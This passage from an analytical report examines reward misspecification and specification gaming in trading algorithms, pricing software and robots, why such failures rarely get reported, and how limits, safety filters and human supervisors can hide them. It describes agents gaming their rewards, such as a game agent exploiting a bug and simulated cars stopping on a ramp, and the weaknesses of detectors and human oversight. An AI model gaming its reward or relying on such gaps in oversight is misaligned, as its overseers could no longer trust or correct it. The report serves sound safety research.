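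Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest the function. So when customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had gone through. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

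Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

This was a software bug. Power Peg had no score to maximise, so the case does not meet the first condition. Someone who saw only the trades could easily have suspected another cause, such as a learning program rewarded for every share it traded. The SEC could rule this out because it traced the fault to a particular server and to a change made seven years earlier. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

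An investigation this thorough could reveal a misspecified reward, but the SEC's case didn't depend on what caused the orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for inadequate controls, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. If a policy trained on a misspecified reward had sent the same orders, the SEC could have brought much the same case without examining the reward.

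### A program written as a decoy

Courts have looked more closely at a program's purpose when they had to judge its owner's intentions. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader in New Jersey, had a programmer write software that placed a small order on one side of the market and several large orders on the other. The large orders made it look as if the price was about to move, which encouraged other traders to accept the small one. The software then cancelled the large orders, usually within a fraction of a second, and did the same in the opposite direction.

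A jury convicted Coscia of fraud and spoofing in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders had filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act like a decoy.

The objective is unusually clear here, and the behaviour served it well. But the case fails the fourth condition because Coscia wanted that behaviour, and it fails the first because the program carried out a written plan.

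Suppose instead that a firm had trained a policy on profit and it had learned to spoof, as Byrd's simulated agent did. The exchange's records could look almost the same, with many small orders filled and large ones cancelled. No programmer could testify about a decoy, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone intended from the start to cancel the orders. The statistics that helped to convict Coscia can expose spoofing, but they can't show whether someone deliberately programmed it or a policy learned it from a carelessly chosen reward. To show that the reward was responsible, prosecutors would need the reward function and the training records.

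### A lawsuit over an AI-run fund

Private lawsuits can also reveal information about a secret system. The investment firm Tyndaris used a system called K1 to manage money for a company owned by Samathur Li, a Hong Kong investor. Its developers said K1 could read news and social media, estimate investors' mood and predict movements in US stock futures. According to Bloomberg's 2019 account of the dispute, K1 controlled $2.5 billion, most of it borrowed, and lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018.

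Tyndaris sued in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. Li's company countersued for about $23 million, arguing that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. Part of the dispute was about a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell automatically once the price reaches a set level. Li's side said a system as sophisticated as Tyndaris had described would not have triggered it.

The public learned from the case roughly what data K1 used, how its predictions became trades and what Li said he had been promised, but not what objective K1 had been trained on. K1 may only have made forecasts that a fixed rule turned into trades, with no reward for trading. The loss could have come from a bad prediction, a badly placed stop-loss or bad luck, none of which would be specification gaming. The parties reportedly settled before a trial in which expert witnesses might have distinguished between the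 explanations.

The lawsuit concerned one client's large loss. An execution algorithm that cost its users an extra hundredth of a percent on every order might cost them more in total, but no single client would have much reason to sue.

### German petrol stations with undisclosed software

Outsiders can sometimes study secret algorithms even when no disaster or court case has exposed them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol prices in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations set pump prices rather than trade, but the researchers faced the same problem Goldstein describes. Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, and *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) notes that such information is rarely available.

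German price-disclosure rules supplied detailed records of every station's prices. In a summary of the study, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that the researchers looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour that the software was likely to affect:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
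- how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices
- how strongly it reacted to local weather

For each station and each measure, they tested every possible week to see whether behaviour before it differed from behaviour after it. In its simplest form, such a test compares how well one average fits the whole period with how well two separate averages fit:

$$F = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{S_2/(n-2)}$$

Here S₁ is the sum of squared differences from the single average, S₂ is the same sum using a separate average for each part, and n is the number of weeks. Suppose a station changes its price 5, 6, 5, 9, 10 and 9 times a day in six successive weeks. Splitting the data after the third week gives S₁ = 25.3, S₂ = 1.33 and F = 72. Splitting the data after the second week gives F = 2.6, so the end of the third week is the better candidate for the break.

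One break could have many causes, such as a new manager or a rival closing down, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if the best candidate breaks for at least two of the four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Some of these matches could be chance, because the method picks a best week even for a station where nothing happened. But chance matches would be spread over the whole period, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when promotional material suggests the software became widely available.

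### What happened to margins

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its business is already improving. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its headquarters supported the software, perhaps with a subsidy. They then measured how margins changed with the part of adoption that this support predicted. The approach assumes that headquarters did not raise margins in some other way at the same time, such as by adopting a new pricing policy for the whole brand.

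On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%, which would be an extra 1.2 cents a litre for a station that had been earning 8 cents a litre above its costs. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them had adopted, compared with markets where none had, but did not rise when only some had.

Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins for stations with no local rivals. This counts against the main objection, that the software might raise margins without weakening competition, simply by noticing when drivers will pay more. Software that did this should also help a station without rivals. After every station in a market had adopted the software, each also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, while its response to price increases stayed the same. A station that expects its rivals to match any cut immediately has little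 to gain from making one. This resembles the restraint of Dou and colleagues' simulated traders, although no researcher could inspect the petrol software to check.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a December 2020 version of their paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used three measures of behaviour and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. A working paper from the same year, listed under Assad's name, estimated that margins rose 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in markets with two stations that had both adopted. The results depend on how the researchers identify the software, because they can't observe it directly.

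They also couldn't see which program each station used. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a developer whose software many German stations adopted. If two rivals bought the same program, their prices might have moved together because of its design or because it shared information between them. If they used different programs, each might have learned independently to avoid price cuts. The study's data can't distinguish these explanations, and Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

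According to Clark and Ershov, developers' promotional material describes programs that learn from experience and seek to maximise profit, often without human intervention. If that is accurate, the first three conditions for specification gaming are plausibly met. The fourth probably isn't, because nothing suggests the station owners were unhappy with higher margins.

A similar study of trading would need records of each account over time, which public price feeds do not provide. Regulators have such records, and in Europe they could use the algorithm codes to avoid much of the guesswork about adoption. They could check, for instance, whether a firm's trading costs or cancelled orders changed sharply when a new code appeared. To find out whether the firm wanted the change, they would still have to ask what the algorithm was trained to maximise.

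## Why a known failure may stay unpublished

A company that finds a flaw in the reward function of its robot or trading program can usually fix it without telling anyone outside the company. Few laws require a report unless the flaw has caused serious harm, and the people who know the details often have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet. This could explain some of the missing cases, although it is a better explanation for warehouses and trading desks than for cars on public roads.

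### Six filters between a failure and a database

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope.

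A case has to pass all six filters, so the pass rates multiply. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, one failure in 64 would reach the database. If the second filter let through only a tenth, one in 320 would. These rates are invented, but the second filter is probably the hardest for reward misspecification to pass, because someone has to identify the reward as the cause.

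A warehouse arm whose reward counts successful lifts might learn to grab items that are stuck together, because a clump is easier to grip than a single bottle. Some customers would then receive two bottles of shampoo instead of one. The company might never learn of the failure, since a customer who gets a free bottle may not complain. Automated monitoring also misses some failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a finding by Yan and colleagues that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

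### Flaws that engineers fix themselves

Developers replace many flawed rewards through trial and error before deployment. Rejected rewards accumulate even faster when software does the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The method kept the best and dropped the other seven. Some of the seven may have just been hard to learn from, but the method would also have dropped a reward that a policy had gamed. A robot company would have little reason to write up any of these rejected rewards.

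A failure that appears after release often becomes an ordinary bug report. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people at 12 organisations working on driverless cars. One engineering manager described reviewing the images on which a model had failed, working out why, and adding more images of those situations to the training data. If the retrained model no longer failed, the manager said, "that meant that you fixed that issue".

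An engineer could treat the shampoo problem the same way. More training pictures of stuck bottles might help the arm separate them, and the double grabs would become rarer even though the reward still counted lifts. The company would then record the problem as a solved vision problem, and anyone who later searched its records for reward failures would miss this one.

Even insiders can have difficulty finding old failures. Another interviewee said engineers could not easily pull up the 20 situations their vehicles had handled worst, because there was so much data in so many formats.

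*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap for AI agents, which are mostly software. General incident databases record harms only after they become public, and nobody collects the subtler failures that companies regularly discover internally.

### Why companies keep safety data private

Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people at driverless-car companies to find out why these companies rarely share data on crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful, and one said it was wasteful for so many cars to collect the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area. They didn't consider privacy a serious obstacle, since most of their companies already blurred people's faces.

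They worried much more about what the data would reveal to competitors. A company's choice of which events to record and label shows how it defines safety. The format of the data gives clues about its machine learning system, and a collection of failures shows where its cars are weakest. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, someone with the data could also infer the company's internal metrics and goals.

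Liability was another concern. Many rare events involve human drivers doing something illegal, such as using a phone, so recordings of them raise awkward questions about who is responsible. Interviewees also thought owning more data made a company more responsible for improving safety.

The researchers conducted these interviews in 2023 and recruited participants through their own professional networks. The interviews covered crash data, not reward functions. But a reward function reveals a company's priorities much more directly than crash recordings do, so a company that protects its recordings will probably protect its reward function too.

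A trading firm may have even more to lose. Suppose it admits that its execution program was rewarded too heavily for finishing orders on time and therefore rushes to buy near each deadline. Other traders could buy shares shortly before the deadline and sell them to the program at a higher price. Even an account of a fixed flaw might help them guess how the new version behaves.

Legal protection for secrets can add to this reluctance. Tesla used it to withhold its robotaxi crash narratives, and European reports of suspicious trades are confidential by law. A company's lawyers may also object to a public statement that its reward was wrong, because an injured person could quote it in court. There is less direct evidence for this last reason, although the interviewees' worries about liability are consistent with it.

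Listed companies must tell American investors about important risks. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. The companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%. This figure leaves out recall notices and blog posts, so it understates how often companies disclose incidents. It also covers only incidents that were already public, so it doesn't measure how many remain hidden.

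A small failure would rarely belong in such a filing anyway, because the test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the risk important. Amazon's filings had named the relevant type of risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because one incident hardly matters to a company of that size.

### What databases and journals accept

An engineer who wanted to publicise the shampoo case could submit it to the AI Incident Database. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), anyone can submit an incident, and the database accepts near harms as well as harms. But submission is voluntary and unrewarded, and the engineer could lose their job if the details are confidential. The editors might also reasonably decide that a free bottle of shampoo is neither a harm nor a near harm.

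The AI incident databases were inspired by aviation but have no investigators like aviation's, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains. They rely mainly on news and trade reports. A newer collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), warns against using its public reports to estimate failure rates, because they are a selected set of disclosures.

Publishing the failure in a journal article would be even harder, because readers would need the reward function and enough of the training setup to check the claim. Those are the details the company most wants to protect. Academic researchers who find a flaw in someone else's published reward model don't have this problem.

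### Who has to report an AI incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the harms that count are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

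The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, changed the timetable for high-risk systems. The trade news site Forkast reports that the new dates are December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

It is unclear whether the Omnibus also delays Article 73. An online copy of the EU AI Act gives August 2, 2026 as the article's start date, and the article is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties. But AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, says the EU postponed "the provisions defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems". The duty to report may therefore already be in force, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules defining high-risk systems apply. According to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully appointed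 the authorities that oversee the Act, and would receive the reports, in June 2026.

Even when fully in force, Article 73 will leave out many robots and nearly all trading algorithms. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* lists machinery and vehicles among the products with the 2028 date. Article 73 could cover an industrial robot if its AI performs a safety function, but the Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle-safety laws. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes credit scoring but not trading.

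American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which train very general models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trains only walking policies or execution algorithms is far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. If a frontier model were controlling a robot and the loss of control injured someone, the model's developer might have to report it, but the robot maker would not.

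As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a law that specifically requires AI incidents to be reported. Rules for particular products, such as NHTSA's crash-reporting order, are separate.

### Near misses and objectives

A near miss is especially useful for finding a bad reward, because engineers can study what the system was optimizing for before anyone gets hurt. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission lists early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73 of the EU AI Act. But Sidhu and colleagues report that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, and they found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI.

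| Scheme | Who reports | Are near misses covered? | Could it cover a robot maker or trading firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No | Some robot makers, probably not trading firms |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Only deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Only if it trains a frontier model |
| EU cybersecurity law | Companies and other parties | Yes, voluntarily | Yes, but only for cybersecurity |
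| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots and other aviation workers | Yes, voluntarily | No |

Some other industries have wider reporting duties. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a nuclear rule that operators must report anything that could have caused a fault in the backup system for removing heat, even if no fault occurred. A similar rule for factories might cover a robot arm that swung toward a worker but hit a fence.

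Mandatory near-miss reporting would produce many reports of little value. EU cybersecurity law keeps this reporting voluntary. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) considers that sensible because sorting the useful reports from the rest would be expensive.

None of the AI laws requires companies to file a report because a system's objective is wrong. The EU Act defines an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives", but companies have to report only the harm. A regulator could still ask about the objective afterwards, as it could about any other possible cause.

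### What aviation does differently

Suppose a tired pilot misreads a sign and taxis onto a runway where another plane is about to land, but the second plane climbs away and nobody is hurt. The pilot can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites this system as an example of confidential reporting and notes that aviation also offers limited immunity from enforcement.

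The pilot has two main protections. NASA, which cannot punish anyone, removes names and other identifying details. The FAA generally waives a fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded. NASA publishes many of the anonymised accounts in a searchable database, so other pilots can learn about the confusing sign.

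*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reports from legal liability in Europe and set up independent investigators. The EU has taken a small step in that direction for the largest general-purpose models by not treating a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This protection is much weaker than a promise not to impose a fine.

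Parts of aviation's incident reporting system would be hard to copy. A pilot reports a personal mistake, whereas an engineer who describes a faulty reward reveals an employer's secret. Anonymity would also be difficult in an industry with so few companies. If a report described a large driverless taxi service in Phoenix, for example, readers could easily guess the operator.

Competition is the greatest obstacle to publishing a known failure. Companies that build driverless cars or trading algorithms compete on the software itself, whereas airlines fly many of the same aircraft into the same airports and give away very little by warning each other about a bad airport sign. A failure report would be most useful to other designers if it included the reward function, but that would also make it most useful to competitors.

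A company could sometimes warn others about a failure with a short description that doesn't give away its formula. A maker of warehouse robots, for example, could report that "the reward counted lifts but not items." Sandhaus and colleagues suggest something similar for driving, a shared simulator of dangerous road situations where companies could learn from one another's difficult cases without revealing their models. Such sharing would work less well for trading, because even a one-sentence description of a program's habits could be worth money to another trader.

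### Where secrecy explains less

If a driverless car drove in circles around a city square, someone would soon film it, whatever its maker wanted. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates is very likely to enter a public database. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's violations without the company's help.

Public pressure can also force companies to say more. Cruise recalled its software after its car dragged a pedestrian, and Tesla eventually released its crash narratives. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the Cruise recall and Meta's decision to shut down Facebook's face recognition to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to securities disclosure. A business customer can also demand an explanation, but a robot maker would probably answer the warehouse's question about the shampoo in a private email.

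Companies have also become more willing to warn investors about AI failures in general. Among incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, the share involving a type of risk the company had never mentioned in its filings fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. But a general warning that driver-assistance software may cause accidents doesn't explain any particular accident. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, but readers can't tell from those warnings what its software was optimising.

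Bystanders would report spectacular failures on public roads, so secrecy is a weak explanation for the lack of them. It better explains why outsiders can't trace the failures they do see to a reward function. In a warehouse or on a trading desk, the company may be the only one to notice a failure.

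## How limited actions and human supervision can hide a wrong reward

Secrecy can explain the lack of public evidence only for failures that a company knows about. A robot or trading program with a badly wrong reward may still behave well for years, because it can't take the actions its reward favours or because a person steps in before it does. The company then has no failure to publish.

### A trader that can buy only 20 units

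Suppose a bank uses a trading agent to buy an asset for a client in blocks of 20 units. The bank carelessly rewards the agent for the change in value of the bank's own account, which holds contracts that gain 10,000 times any rise in the asset's price. Each unit the agent buys raises the price by 0.001, and buying q units costs 0.01q². The reward for one purchase is

$$R(q) = 10{,}000 \times 0.001\,q - 0.01\,q^2 = 10q - 0.01q^2$$

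With no limit, the agent does best by buying 500 units. This pushes the price up by 0.5, so the contracts gain 5,000 and the trading costs 2,500. Simulated agents have learned to manipulate financial benchmarks in a similar way.

If an order limit stops the agent at 20 units, its best policy is to buy 20, which is what the client wanted, even though the reward function hasn't changed. The price rises by only 0.02. If the price typically moves by 0.1 between trades anyway, an analyst would need about 100 trades before the average rise was twice its standard error.

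| Order limit | Units bought | Price rise | Reward | Extra reward per unit if the limit rose slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.02 | 196 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 900 | 8 |
| None | 500 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 0 |

The first unit adds almost 10 to the reward, and at the limit of 20, another unit would still add about 9.6. The limit has therefore barely weakened the incentive to push up the price.

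A small action space hides a wrong reward only if the best action it allows is close to the intended one. The flaw in a trading agent's reward would show, for example, if the agent bought 20 units on a day when its client wanted none. Luo and colleagues' robot arm learned to pull the wrong drawer even when its training was limited to choosing among 24 patterns of random noise.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulations

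Before 2022, researchers had collected many examples of reward hacking but had done little systematic work on when it happens. Pan and colleagues used their nine wrong rewards to study this, by varying how capable the agents were. The policy's choices differed between the four simulations:

- Traffic: the policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers.
- Epidemic: each day the policy tightens, loosens or keeps the social-distancing rules, which have five levels.
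- Blood sugar: every five minutes the policy chooses an insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- Riverraid: the policy flies a plane in an Atari game, with 18 possible actions.

| Simulation | Intended objective | Flaw in the reward | Did the true score fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
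| Traffic | Same | Speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Points scored with smooth flying | Too little weight on smoothness | No |
| Riverraid | Points scored | Penalty for shooting | No |
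| Blood sugar | Low cost to the patient | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

The results in the table come mainly from varying the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more of the wrong reward and scored lower on the true objective. In four of the five harmful cases, the true score dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size and the policy began to behave quite differently, as when the cars stopped on the highway ramp.

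In the epidemic case, larger networks tightened the rules early, before intensive-care wards filled. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, which is a good result if politics doesn't matter. A real government might struggle to enforce strict rules when few people seem to be ill.

Whether the blood-sugar case is a failure depends on the patient. The larger network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The treatment cost more overall, at about $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Pan and colleagues count this as harm because they took a poorer patient's expenses as the true objective. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network.

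The shooting penalty in Riverraid was mostly harmless. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in a single simulation.

| Change | Simulation | Wrong reward | True score |
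|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| More testing for infection, so better information | Epidemic | About the same | Fell slightly |
| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic | About the same | Fell |

Only the test of finer control concerns the action space. The researchers rounded each acceleration the policy chose to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1, for example, a choice of 0.4 becomes 0, while a step of 0.1 leaves it at 0.4. With smaller steps, the agents earned no more reward, but their true score got worse.

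This supports the idea that restricting an agent's actions can hide a flawed reward, but the evidence comes from only one simulation and one size of network. Rounding also makes an agent's actions less precise without reducing their range. A car with coarse controls can still brake hard, whereas the capped trader can't place a large order.

Relaxing a limit gradually and watching for trouble may not reveal a problem in time. The sudden drops occurred as networks grew, not as limits loosened, but they show that the score on the true objective can hold steady until it collapses. Checking whether the reward correlates with the true objective might not help either, since the two were positively correlated in most cases, even for policies that had learned to exploit the reward.

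Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Their detectors gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one between 45% and 89% of the time, depending on the detector and the task. Random guessing would give 50%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

### Later tests of capability and limits

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) supports the idea that giving an agent fewer actions to choose from can reduce gaming. It describes an agent that learned to navigate software screens. The agent could click on something or declare the task complete, and the reward depended mainly on its last step. In one training run, the reward rose quickly while the agent's outputs became much shorter, because it had found a shortcut instead of learning where to click. The researchers responded by reducing the variety of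 actions.

Another limit is on how far ahead an agent learns to plan. In a test from *MONA* (2025), a simulated agent that pushes boxes can cheat by blocking a camera with them. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimise over more steps without learning to cheat. Warehouse arms that choose one grasp at a time plan only a very short way ahead.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding models' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, the opposite of the trend Pan and colleagues found, though even the strongest had some gap. Both results may well be right, because a coding model can read a specification and work out what its author meant, while a traffic policy receives only a numerical reward.

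None of these studies varied how finely an agent could act. The claim about action resolution still depends largely on one traffic experiment.

### What each safeguard leaves in place

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two ways to deal with reward hacking. Designers can change the reward, or they can change the agent's surroundings so that a loophole no longer works. The distinction is not always clear, but most safeguards on deployed systems leave the reward unchanged.

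| Safeguard | Does it remove the incentive? | What it does instead | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | No | Blocks or changes the action | The proposed and executed actions, if the company keeps both |
| Order or position limit | No | Blocks large actions | Rejected orders, but none if the agent has learned to stay within the limit |
| Kill switch | No | Stops further actions after trouble starts | The time of the shutdown and what led to it |
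| Frozen policy | No | Prevents learning after release | A version that engineers can run again |
| Staged release | No | Limits how many people a failure can affect | Differences between the old and new versions |
| Human takeover | No | Blocks an action or corrects its result | The time, and sometimes a reason |

Waymo's cars have a safety filter, the validation layer, which according to Waymo checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, as a "hard backstop". The layer is itself an AI system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it may have a flawed reward function of its own.

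Waymo calls the layer independent, but in an earlier description of the system it says that one component of its main model produces both the car's possible paths and signals for checking them. An error in that component could therefore affect both. The layer also did not stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses in 2025. Waymo doesn't say in either description how many paths the layer rejects.

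A limit on order size is weak if the agent can place more orders. In the trading example, if each price increase persists, 25 orders of 20 units raise the price by 0.5, the same as one order of 500 units, but cost 100 in total instead of 2,500. A limit on the agent's total holdings would prevent this.

A kill switch can't undo trades a program has already made, so even a perfect one would have helped Knight Capital only from the moment someone used it.

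Freezing a policy stops it from learning new loopholes after deployment, but the policy keeps any it learned in training. Freezing also makes problems easier to investigate, because engineers can retest the same version in the same situation. If the policy had kept learning, the version that caused the problem might no longer exist.

Staged release works best against frequent failures. Suppose a flaw appears once every million miles. A trial with 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 500 days on average to encounter it, so the company could reasonably approve the release after a faultless two-month trial. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would then encounter the flaw every three or four days.

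### Policies that lose their filter

Researchers can test what a safety filter hides by training a policy with the filter on and then switching it off. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *CBF-RL* with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

Their filter limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle:

$$\text{approach speed} \le \alpha \times \text{gap}$$

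Suppose α is 1 per second. A robot 2 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second. At half a metre, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. If the policy outputs 1.5 metres per second at that distance, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5, the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or extra penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
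| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra penalty | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and extra penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The basic reward gives the robot up to 20 points for each time step of progress towards the goal and deducts only 1 point for hitting something. A robot that crashes halfway scores far more than one that stays put, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' parked-car test. With the filter on, the robot still succeeded 98.8% of the time, so nobody watching it would have had reason to check the crash penalty.

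However, the reward can't explain everything. The policies trained with and without the filter had the same basic reward, but the one trained with it did worse once the filter was removed. It had probably learned to steer as if the filter would always correct it.

Yang and colleagues add a penalty when the policy proposes a movement that breaks the safety rule. This penalty changes the incentive and accounts for nearly all of the improvement without a filter. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate only from 91.9% to 92.7%.

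*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a more extreme result with three simulated robots crossing the same space. A policy trained using soft actor-critic, a common learning method, with a safety filter on collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was turned off. All the robots still reached their goals, so a company that measured only arrivals would have seen a perfect score.

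This reward penalised collisions, but the filter prevented them during training, so the policy never received the penalty. The filter also turned many dangerous proposals into the same safe movement. If that movement earned a good reward, the learning method could credit the dangerous proposals. A policy that fails without its filter may therefore have had a sensible reward but too little experience.

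Gadipudi and colleagues reduced collisions to 8.0% with a method that learns only from the movements the robots actually made. When they also taught the policy to copy the filter's corrections in invented near-collisions, the three robots had no collisions. With 16 robots, 7.0% of episodes still had a collision. The researchers also flew small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

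A penalty for unsafe proposals is less dependable than Yang and colleagues' results suggest. In Gadipudi and colleagues' comparison, policies trained with such a penalty collided in at most 4% of episodes with one robot, but in up to 67% with three. The comparison was a test of a rival method, but it used the same filter and tried several weights for the penalty.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar problem in a snake video game. Some agents lost 100 points whenever the filter blocked a move. Despite this penalty, they played worse without the filter than an agent that had trained without one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests switching the filter off gradually, so that the agent sometimes experiences the results of its bad choices. This is reasonable in a simulator but much less so for a car in traffic.

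### How well people notice slow faults

A human supervisor can hide a wrong reward in much the same way. If a safety driver brakes before every difficult merge, the recordings show only successful merges. Waymo argues that driving without a person exposes situations that people "might unconsciously smooth over". The reasoning is sound, though Waymo has a commercial interest in it because some of its competitors use human supervision.

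Supervisors are usually better at noticing sudden danger than a small, persistent fault. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues asked people to supervise an automated car in a driving simulator in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020). During each 15-second trial, the steering developed a fault without warning. Some faults were urgent and others were almost too small to matter.

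The drivers took longer to respond to slower faults. In the researchers' fitted model, the average driver took over after about 1.3 seconds when the car would leave its lane in 2.5 seconds, and after about 2.9 seconds when it would leave in 5 seconds. Drivers still had more time to spare with the slower faults, and they left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

In about 14% of trials, the driver had not taken over by the end. The faults in these trials were probably mostly mild and needed no urgent action, but mild faults are the most similar to what a slightly wrong reward would produce. For example, a car that always drives a little too close to one side of its lane could complete many trips before anyone decided to intervene.

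The experiment probably makes supervisors look more attentive than they would be at work. Every trial contained a fault, and participants knew that watching for faults was their job. When they also had to listen for certain letters, they took over slightly later and turned the wheel about 12% less than they normally would have in the same situation. Mole and colleagues' model predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible real failures.

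In practice, a supervisor may go months without seeing a serious fault. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how reliable automation turns people from active controllers into passive supervisors. When something goes wrong, they may have trouble working out what happened and what to do, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem.

People also follow bad advice. In an experiment from *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated aid's recommendation 56.6% of the time when it was wrong and 75.3% of the time when it was right. Making the aid's reasoning more visible did not clearly change how often they followed wrong recommendations.

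These percentages also show why a count of overrides is hard to interpret. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. At the experiment's rates, people would reject about 4 of the wrong ones and 245 of the right ones, so fewer than 2% of the overrides would involve a wrong recommendation. Supervisors would probably trust such a reliable aid more than the participants did, but some of their overrides would still be mistakes or personal preferences.

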